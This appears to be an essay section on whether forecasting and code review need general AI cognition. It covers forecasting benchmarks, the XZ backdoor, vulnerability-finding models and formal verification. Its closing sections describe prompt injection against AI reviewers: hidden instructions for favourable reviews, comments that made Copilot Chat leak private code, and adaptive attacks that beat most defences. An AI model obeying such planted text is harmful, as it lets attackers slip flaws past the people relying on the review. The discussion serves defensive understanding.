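Forecasting looks like the strongest case for the view that some narrow tasks need general cognition. A forecasting service has an even narrower interface than a translator. It takes a question, such as whether a certain party will win the next election in Nepal, and returns a probability. The questions can be about anything, just as texts can, but their answers don't exist yet, whereas an author has already decided what a text means by the time it reaches a translator. Weather models also predict the future, but they learn from decades of records of one atmosphere, while many elections, wars and court cases have no close precedent.

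### How to score a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong by itself, so researchers score many forecasts together. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance, and four of them happen. Those four forecasts each score 0.2², or 0.04, and the fifth scores 0.8², or 0.64, so the average is 0.16. Forecasting 100% for every event would give an average of 0.20, and forecasting 50% would give 0.25.

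If an event's true chance is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second part disappears when p equals q, so honest forecasts get the best expected score. The first part is unavoidable, so even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.16 on events with an 80% chance. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, think people are already close to this limit on geopolitical questions and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans there. If they are right, no forecaster can be clearly superhuman at such questions, however much it knows.

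A forecaster who knows very little can also score well if most of the questions have the same answer. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, therefore compared language models with a base-rate forecast, which gives every question a probability equal to the share of all the questions that turned out yes. They used questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave the models only the question. On about 1,500 questions from mid-2025 onwards, the base-rate forecast scored 0.216, while four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192.

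The four models did only 11% to 15% better than a forecast that ignores the questions. The best of them, Opus 4.1, was the only one whose training data probably ended before the test period began, so remembering the outcomes doesn't explain its lead. Other models have since overtaken these, but the result suggests that extensive general knowledge doesn't help much in forecasting without recent information.

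### How the leading systems work

The leading systems therefore do research before they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the system built by the company Cassi AI, which works roughly like this:

1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves current information and filters out anything irrelevant or out of date.
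3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Other developers use variations on this design. GreeneiBot2, which won a contest for forecasting bots in spring 2026, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and combines the results of several runs. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple bots for comparison. It prompts them to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also instructs them to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

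Scott Alexander, who reviewed Drexler's report in 2019, tried a system from the company FutureSearch for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, the time drug approval takes, people's reluctance to use a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and the lack of reliable figures on how many colds people get. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question, though all three forecasts could be wrong.

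In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that research can replace much of what people call judgement. He says human forecasters often rely on intuition because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

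These examples support de Neufville's point about judgement, but they also show how much breadth the research requires. A system can look up the Ethiopian results instead of memorising them, but it needs to read Amharic, recognise which table matters and understand how votes become seats. It also has to use what it already understands to decide which past events are similar enough to count. A forecast about an incumbent president facing a recession could draw on all incumbents, all recessions, or the few cases of both, and the three groups may give very different probabilities.

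### Small models trained to forecast

A small model trained only to forecast would be better evidence that forecasting doesn't require general cognition. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to building one in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Their model, OpenForecaster8B, has 8 billion weights. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into questions with short answers, usually a name or a place, and kept 52,183 of the questions. They trained the model on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On the news questions, they rewarded it both for correct answers and for stating the right level of confidence.

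More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the researchers had to clean the data. When they trained a model without removing such clues, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model about 15 times its size. It did worse than a few larger models on Metaculus questions. OpenForecaster8B used passages from news articles published at least a month before each answer was known. Such passages raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models that Chandak and colleagues tested.

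Chandak and colleagues built OpenForecaster8B, a small forecasting model, from the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B. Forecasting practice also made its confidence more accurate on tests of science and general knowledge, so the effects of the specialised training extended beyond forecasting. As with the translators adapted from general models, its success doesn't show how well a network would do if it had learned only forecasting.

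Such a network would have trouble learning from outcomes alone. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who correctly says 30% will look badly wrong three times in ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) attributes several small models' failure to match larger ones that had no special training to this noise. It reports better results from training on prices in busy prediction markets, where a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 30 cents. But a model trained this way learns to imitate the traders, who already have a broad understanding of the world.

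### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains only questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are due. Half of the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market questions", taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. Epoch AI explains that a score of 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The score is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

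In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's system, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

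A high p-value can result from too little data as well as from equal ability. The institute wrote that the substantially overlapping margins of error were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also warned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment that was becoming less reliable. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by the start of December.

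Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected mainly that the human forecasts were old. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it also pointed out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better than individuals. It further objected that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. One superforecaster quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* said that with enough AI entries, one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance.

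Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection about teams is fair, because the benchmark probably underestimates what the best humans can do. The date matters mainly because the AI systems have been answering different questions since 2024, since people's forecasting ability probably hasn't changed much. The human score on market questions is also based on only 57 questions.

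### A closer contest on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, called FutureEval, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions during the same period. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another.

The teams' head-to-head score is logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave the outcome 70% and the bots 57%, the bots would score about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season so far:

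| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A gap of 0.26 points is tiny, equivalent to the difference between forecasts of 70% and 69.8%. The p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would be very common between equal teams. The margin of error gives a better idea of how close the teams are, and in spring the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. When the professionals said 70%, the bots' typical equivalent could plausibly have been from 67% to 72%. The gap had been far larger a year earlier.

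The best professionals still did better than every individual bot, though only four of the ten did so in summer, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots didn't make a better team, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The type of question may matter too. In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). This fits the idea that AI systems are strongest where there is plenty of data, but the comparisons included only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern could be due to chance.

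Alexander (2026) makes a bolder claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, and that off-the-shelf models such as ChatGPT are only about six months behind specialised systems. One bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and machines, and another was leading the summer one in late August. But these tournaments have only a few dozen questions, so luck can affect the rankings a lot, and de Neufville compares them to exhibition matches. There is good evidence that the best systems match top human forecasters on short-term questions like these, but not yet that they are clearly better.

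### How to score well without understanding the question

Even matching human forecasters doesn't prove that a system has a broad world model, because the system can copy other people's forecasts. Each ForecastBench market question comes with a price from the original platform, recorded ten days before forecasts are due. If a contract costs 3 cents, a program can answer "3%" without reading the question. If the event doesn't happen, the program gets a Brier score of 0.0009, where 0 is perfect.

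Copying market prices works because they are usually good forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts in which crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic errors in some important areas. Traders produce these prices by reading the news, arguing and risking money. A program that copies them is like the man in Block's example who seemed brilliant at chess because he relayed moves between two grandmasters.

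Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a program that submitted the market price it was given would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's market questions, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The benchmark's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than an uninformed guess. When given the price, they scored 68.1, less than if they had copied it exactly.

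Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 market questions whose answers were known. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Tested individually, both were significantly better than the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. But about 90 entries were good enough that their true advantage could have been zero, and chance alone would make about two of those look significantly better than the market.

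Luck alone probably doesn't explain these two results, because other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus tested them, so they weren't simply the best of a large batch. The test was also slightly too strict, because it compared forecasts with the price on the day they were due (Brier score 0.077) instead of the older price forecasters were shown (0.084). Some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they saw. In a simpler comparison with that older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it would have.

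Two good forecasters with the same information should often agree, so a forecast close to the market price isn't necessarily a copy of it. The human superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. But a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, as summarised by Good Judgment, provides direct evidence of borrowing. An AI system did as well as the market, and its written reasons for one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Some developers use market prices deliberately. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) describes a method that starts from the market price and uses a language model only to adjust it in light of other evidence.

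Dataset questions have no market price to copy, but past frequencies can serve a similar purpose. Suppose there are a thousand questions, each about whether a different statistic will pass a certain threshold next month. Half of the statistics passed their thresholds in 5% of past months, and the other half in 95%. If the future resembles the past, a program that uses these frequencies as its forecasts will have a Brier score of 0.0475, or about 78 on ForecastBench's scale. The program needs no information about what the statistics measure, because the hard choice of which past cases to compare is already built into the question template.

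For one-off events, however, somebody still has to make that choice. The bots on Metaculus did nearly as well as professionals without seeing the professionals' answers. They might have borrowed from prices for similar questions elsewhere on the web, which could explain part of their success. That is less likely to explain all of it, because the questions covered subjects from space to law and many would have had no close match.

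There is also some evidence that AI forecasts contain information that market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another research-based system, tested it on heavily traded markets. The system's Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a combination of the two did better than either. Averaging a price with a copy of itself, whether exact or randomly altered, would not usually improve it, so the system must have contributed either new information or a correction for a regular error in the prices.

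### Questions that would test original judgement

The simplest improvement would be to score forecasters only on their disagreements with the market. If the market price is m, the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the forecaster's expected gain over the price is

(m − q)² − (p − q)².

A forecaster who copies the market price always gains zero, and any other forecaster gains only if their forecast is closer to the truth than the price was. If the price is 40% and the forecast is 60%, the forecaster gains on average when the true chance is above 50% and loses on average when it is below.

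Comparing two forecasters requires many unrelated disagreements between them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 Senate races from the day before the US elections of November 2026. It gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. About two fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance, the market gave 43%, and the Democrat won. The superforecasters were also more confident than the market about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. These three differences could reflect one good judgement about the national mood rather than a separate insight into each state.

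Forecasters have fewer existing forecasts to copy when a question is open-ended. Chandak and colleagues give the example of predicting which company the US government would buy more than 5% of by September 2025. A forecaster has to think of candidate companies before estimating their chances, and there may be no prediction market on the right one.

Favouring the status quo works less well on other questions. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. One such miss is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, but Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Past rates of progress are a poor guide when progress is speeding up, so a good forecast needs some account of why it is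 speeding up.

A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually as they got smarter, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

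Causal questions are harder still. A recession may help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards, so a bad economy can follow the opposition's victory without being caused by it. A forecaster who knows only which events tend to occur together will get this wrong. Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. No market sets odds on these games, so a system would have to predict the effects of such changes from how the game operates. But Freeciv is a single world with fixed rules, like a far more complicated version of chess, so a narrow model of it might be enough.

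## Do hostile inputs force code reviewers to reason generally?

In most software projects, a programmer proposes a change and somebody else reviews it before it becomes part of the program. An AI service can do the review through a narrow interface, taking the proposed change and returning a list of problems or a verdict. Its inputs are nearly all code, which sounds like a smaller domain than everything people write about. The main reason to expect general cognition in a very good reviewer is that, unlike an election forecaster, it has to handle inputs that people sometimes write to deceive it.

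### The argument from adversaries

1. An attacker chooses what the reviewer sees. However rare a type of change is in ordinary work, the attacker can submit it every time.
2. The attacker looks for changes that the reviewer misunderstands, and can often do this in private by buying the same product and trying one version after another.
3. Any fixed set of rules lets some harmful changes through, so a patient attacker will find one.
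4. To leave no such gap, the reviewer has to work out what an unfamiliar change would do, where it would run and why somebody might want it.
5. That takes broad knowledge and reasoning that transfers, so a reviewer that attackers can't beat has general cognition.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. They shift the question from average performance to the worst case, and they describe how an adversary beat KataGo. Private testing makes a small weakness serious because an attacker can try many times. If a reviewer catches a share p of harmful changes and the attacker makes n independent attempts, at least one gets through with probability 1 − pⁿ. A reviewer that catches 99% of harmful changes has a 63% chance of missing at least one in a hundred attempts.

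The third step has some mathematical support. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never sending a password to a stranger. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. So every automatic reviewer must miss some bad programs, reject some good ones or sometimes fail to answer.

But Rice's theorem also applies to a general-purpose model, because the model is an algorithm, so the fourth step requires something no AI reviewer can do. General reasoning can at best make the gaps fewer and harder to find. Unlike a translator, a code reviewer can also refuse anything it can't show to be safe.

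### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. In March 2024 an engineer discovered that someone had put a backdoor in it, a secret way into other people's computers. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that one part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributors download. Someone who read every change in the project's public repository would have missed that part.

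A reviewer would have needed to know about much more than compression to recognise the attack from the files. The attacker had hidden malicious code in files that looked like test data. Damaged files are normal in a compression project, because programmers need to test how the software handles them. Release archives often contain automatically generated build files that aren't in the repository, so the extra file in XZ's archive wasn't suspicious by itself. The target was ssh, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. Some distributors had modified their ssh server in a way that made it load XZ's library, so the reviewer would also have had to know how distributors combined XZ with other software.

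An account called Jia Tan had done useful work on XZ for about two years, and had become a maintainer after other accounts complained that the original maintainer was too slow. That maintainer, Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the bad archives. A program that checked signatures would have accepted the archives, because the signatures were genuine.

TechTarget quotes Freund as reasoning that either the person making the changes was directly involved or somebody had taken over their computer. Freund thought the second less likely because the person had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

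Freund didn't find the backdoor through such reasoning, though. He noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a narrow tool that detects memory errors, was reporting faults. He was curious enough to work out what these clues meant, after first thinking that only Debian's copy of XZ was affected.

A narrow rule, such as requiring release archives to match the repository exactly, might also have stopped this attack. An attacker who knew the rule would have had to put everything in the repository, where more people might have noticed it, or find another route.

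### What fuzzers and static analysers miss

Programmers already use narrow tools to look for security flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash. FuzzingBrain, a project that combines fuzzing with language models, reported 62 new vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects. These were mostly the kinds that fuzzing finds best, such as memory errors in C and C++ programs.

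Fuzzers have trouble finding flaws that appear only under an unlikely combination of conditions. Suppose a program crashes only if four particular bytes of its input have exactly the right values. At a thousand random guesses a second, a fuzzer would need about 50 days on average to find them. With eight such bytes, it would need more than 500 million years. Modern fuzzers do better by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the program, but this doesn't help when no new part runs until every condition is met.

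A static analyser examines code without running it, using rules such as "text from a stranger must not reach the database unchecked". Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes a standard exercise that can fool such rules. A program makes a list containing "safe", the user's text and "moresafe". It deletes the first item, then puts the second remaining item, "moresafe", in a database query. The user's text never reaches the database, but an analyser that treats the whole list as contaminated will raise a false alarm.

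Fort tested more than 25 general-purpose models, and many made the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently picked the wrong item, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b followed the list correctly. Keeping track of three items takes careful reasoning but almost no knowledge of the world.

Neither kind of tool helps much when a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. For example, a shop's software might let a customer return the same jacket twice and collect two refunds. Nothing crashes, and no data goes where it shouldn't. A programmer could write a rule against double refunds, but only after thinking of the problem, which takes some idea of what a refund is for.

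Language models can use such clues. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that its model studies a project's past fixes to find similar unfixed bugs, and understands a piece of logic well enough to know what input would break it.

### Claude Mythos and the small models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the ability came from "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

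Their method had four steps:

1. The model ranks a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs.
2. Many copies of the model start work, each concentrating on a different file and beginning with the most promising ones.
3. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test its guess.
4. Another copy reads each bug report and judges whether the problem is real and important.

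One of the bugs was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. The program numbers the pieces of each frame and records the numbers in a table, where one number also means "empty". No ordinary video has a frame with enough pieces to reach that number, but an attacker could make one that does, and FFmpeg would then write to the wrong part of its memory. The flaw had been exploitable for 16 years, and fuzzers had missed it despite testing FFmpeg on millions of videos. Someone reading the code could find it by noticing that one number had two meanings.

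The statement about general improvement is good evidence that a model can become very good at this work without special security training, but weaker evidence that the work needs general cognition. Anthropic names improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, not in knowledge of chemistry or history, and training on a vast amount of code will include a lot of material about security anyway. The FFmpeg bug, like the rings that KataGo misjudged, required reasoning about an unfamiliar case within one domain.

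Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, replied within two days. He gave eight small or cheap models the function containing one of Mythos's best-known finds, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, involved numbers so far apart that comparing them gave contradictory results. GPT-OSS-120b explained that flaw in full, but Qwen3 32B labeled the code safe.

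At a reader's suggestion, Fort also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function, three times each. A good reviewer should see that the flaw is gone.

| Model | Found the flaw | Recognised the corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
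| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Most of the models were wrong about the corrected code, and they often gave false technical reasons. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have got full marks in the first column, so the perfect scores there mean less than they seem. Fort accepts that the prompt probably encouraged the models to report flaws, and argues that the system around a model has to filter out such mistakes.

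Other critics questioned how much help the models had received. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE gave them detailed context and hints. The security company Semgrep ran its own test, described in *Needles and haystacks*. Its researchers gave several models the whole file containing a flaw that Mythos had found, and none identified the flaw correctly. When given only the relevant function, none identified it reliably. The models identified it reliably once the prompt described precisely how the flaw worked.

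Fort mainly claims that expertise built into the system can replace some of the model's intelligence, for example by choosing which functions a cheap model should read. AISLE sells such a system, but the claim is plausible for accidental bugs. It is less reassuring against an attacker, who can put the flaw in code that the selection step is least likely to send to the model. Mythos's ranking gives a low score of 1 to files that could not contain a vulnerability, such as a list of constants. A file of compressed test data might also get a low score, and part of the XZ attack was in such a file.

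All but one of the eight small models were general-purpose language models, and the exception, Codestral, is specialised for code in general. Their success therefore shows that a model doesn't have to be very large to spot an isolated flaw, but it is little evidence about whether the model has to be general. IBM's CyberPal 2.0, a family of small models specialised for security, is a closer test. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* reports that these models matched or beat leading general models on security benchmarks. However, their best result was in classifying reported vulnerabilities by type of weakness, which is a very different task from finding new vulnerabilities.

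### How good AI reviewers are now

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that since early 2025, language models have gone from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, to finding over 85%. Over six months, the company's models also flagged more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in real software, of which people had been able to check about 6,000.

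When Anthropic (2026) announced the project that gave companies early access to Mythos, it wrote that AI could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is just short of superhuman. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a similar assessment from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which rated the model as good as elite researchers but had not seen it find an entirely new class of bug. Stronger models have appeared since.

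Judging how much a flaw matters seems to require broader knowledge than finding it. Carlini and colleagues had contractors check 198 of Mythos's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes an examination of 27 findings in which 14 had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. According to the article, severity depends on how people install and use the software, which is hard to tell from the code.

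Everyday code review is a different task because the reviewer sees a proposed change instead of searching a whole program. Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, note that a change can look correct in isolation and still break code elsewhere. In tests by their company, CodeRabbit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more of the labelled bugs.

GitHub now sells code review by a panel of AI models. In the top tier, eight reviewers examine the same change and the service merges their findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). According to a Korean news report, 송's *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (2026), mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% on a budget of $3.

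If two reviewers each missed a third of bugs independently, only a ninth would get past both. The mixed panel still missed about a third, which suggests that its members tend to miss the same bugs. An attacker needs only one change that they all misread. If deliberate flaws were as hard to catch as these bugs, an attacker who could test them privately against the panel would need about three attempts on average to get one through.

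Nobody knows whether deliberate flaws are that hard to catch. In October, *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) introduced GitHub's public benchmark, which consists of representative changes from real projects. Sabotage is extremely rare in such a sample, so a reviewer could do very well on it and still be unable to catch a saboteur like Jia Tan.

### Does more thinking make a model harder to fool?

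Extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but not unbeatable. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers tested whether longer reasoning protected the company's o1-preview and o1-mini language models against inputs designed to mislead them, including web pages with planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, most attacks succeeded less often, in many cases almost never. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

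Longer reasoning helped much less, however, when the rule the model had to follow was ambiguous, and some attacks worked by getting the model to cut its reasoning short. The hardest cases in code review are ambiguous in the same way. A reviewer can think for an hour about an odd-looking test file and still not know whether its author is careless or hostile.

Later in 2025, researchers led by Tong Wu at Princeton found similar gains in open models, but only when the attacker's goal concerned the final answer. If the attacker could see or exploit the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less secure, because a longer chain can go wrong in more places. Extra reasoning can therefore help a reviewer that returns only a verdict, but it can make a reviewer more vulnerable if it reveals its reasoning or uses tools along the way.

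Attackers can buy computing power too. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000, and the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. An attacker can stop after the first success, while a defender has to examine every change.

### Proofs that cover every input

The argument from adversaries assumes that a narrow reviewer's rules are guesses about what attacks look like. Formal verification replaces those guesses with a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property on every input, including inputs no attacker has thought of yet.

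Take a program that copies a stranger's message into 100 spaces in memory, numbered from 0 to 99. Writing beyond the last space is a classic security flaw. The program has a counter, i, which starts at 0. In each round it stops if i has reached 100 or the message has ended. Otherwise it copies one character into space i and adds 1 to i. The proof is short:

1. At the start, i is 0, so it is between 0 and 100.
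2. If i is between 0 and 100 before a round, then either it is 100 and the program stops, or it is at most 99. In the second case space i exists, and adding 1 gives at most 100.
3. So i always stays between 0 and 100, and every character goes into a space that exists.

The proof does not depend on what the message contains, who sent it or why, so no message, however clever, can get around it.

Such proofs used to take experts years for sizable programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from these libraries. Each proof guarantees that the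 program finishes normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

The project took a few weeks. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

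Claude is a general-purpose model, but the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step and accepts only valid ones. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the result and the model can try again. The checker has no broad knowledge. If it is free of bugs, it will never accept a false proof, however many an attacker submits, whereas a reviewer with a 99% catch rate can be expected to miss some.

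So the third step of the argument fails for any fault that someone can define exactly. A project could refuse every change that arrives without a valid proof that it lacks the fault. This would reject some harmless changes but never accept one with the fault, which is consistent with Rice's theorem.

However, Anthropic's proofs would not have stopped the XZ backdoor. They show that a program won't crash, but a backdoor can work without crashing anything. They also don't cover dynamic linking, the process by which one program loads another's code when it starts, which is how XZ's library got into ssh. The property to prove would have been something like "nobody can run commands without a valid key", for the ssh server and everything it loads.

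Proofs about compiled code have the advantage of covering whatever the build process added. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on the x86 processors used in most servers. AI models worked on the proof with guidance from human experts.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, from experience at a company that sells verification, that choosing the property is now the harder part. One of their examples is a deliberately false step in algebra: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). A language model trained to turn mathematics into formal statements wrote this step with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The checker would have been right to accept the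 proof, even though the formal statement didn't match the original algebra.

They also cite tests in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions were almost always grammatical but matched the code only about 46% of the time. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

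Deciding what a program ought to do can take a broad understanding of people and their purposes. But people can make that decision once, before any attack, and the checker can then apply it to every change. An adversary therefore forces someone to think broadly about the program, but it doesn't have to be the reviewer. This works best for small, stable programs with an agreed purpose, whereas most software changes every week and has no written specification. The seL4 operating system kernel has a proof that it does exactly what its specification requires, but it has only about 8,700 lines of C, and writing the specification took experts years.

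### Instructions hidden in the code

Unlike a fuzzer, a language model reviewing code can be persuaded by written text to overlook a flaw. It reads the comments and documentation in a proposed change as well as the code, and it receives all of this in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions. Training teaches the model to obey the developer and treat the rest as material to examine, but this learned tendency can fail. An attacker can exploit this by adding text addressed to the reviewer, which security researchers call prompt injection. The translation models that obeyed a bracketed note in their source text made the same kind of mistake without an attacker.

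People have already used hidden text to try to manipulate other kinds of AI reviewers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 scientific papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable report. Later that year, the company Legit Security showed that hidden comments in a proposed code change could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal private code. GitHub had fixed the weakness by then.

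Defences against prompt injection and similar attacks have often looked better in their developers' tests than against determined opponents. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere examined 12 published defences, most with very low reported success rates for attackers. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

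A narrow interface limits the harm that hostile inputs can do in some services. A reviewer that can only accept or reject a change can't leak a password, even if hidden text tells it to. But someone in Jia Tan's position wants a malicious change accepted, and the restriction doesn't prevent that.

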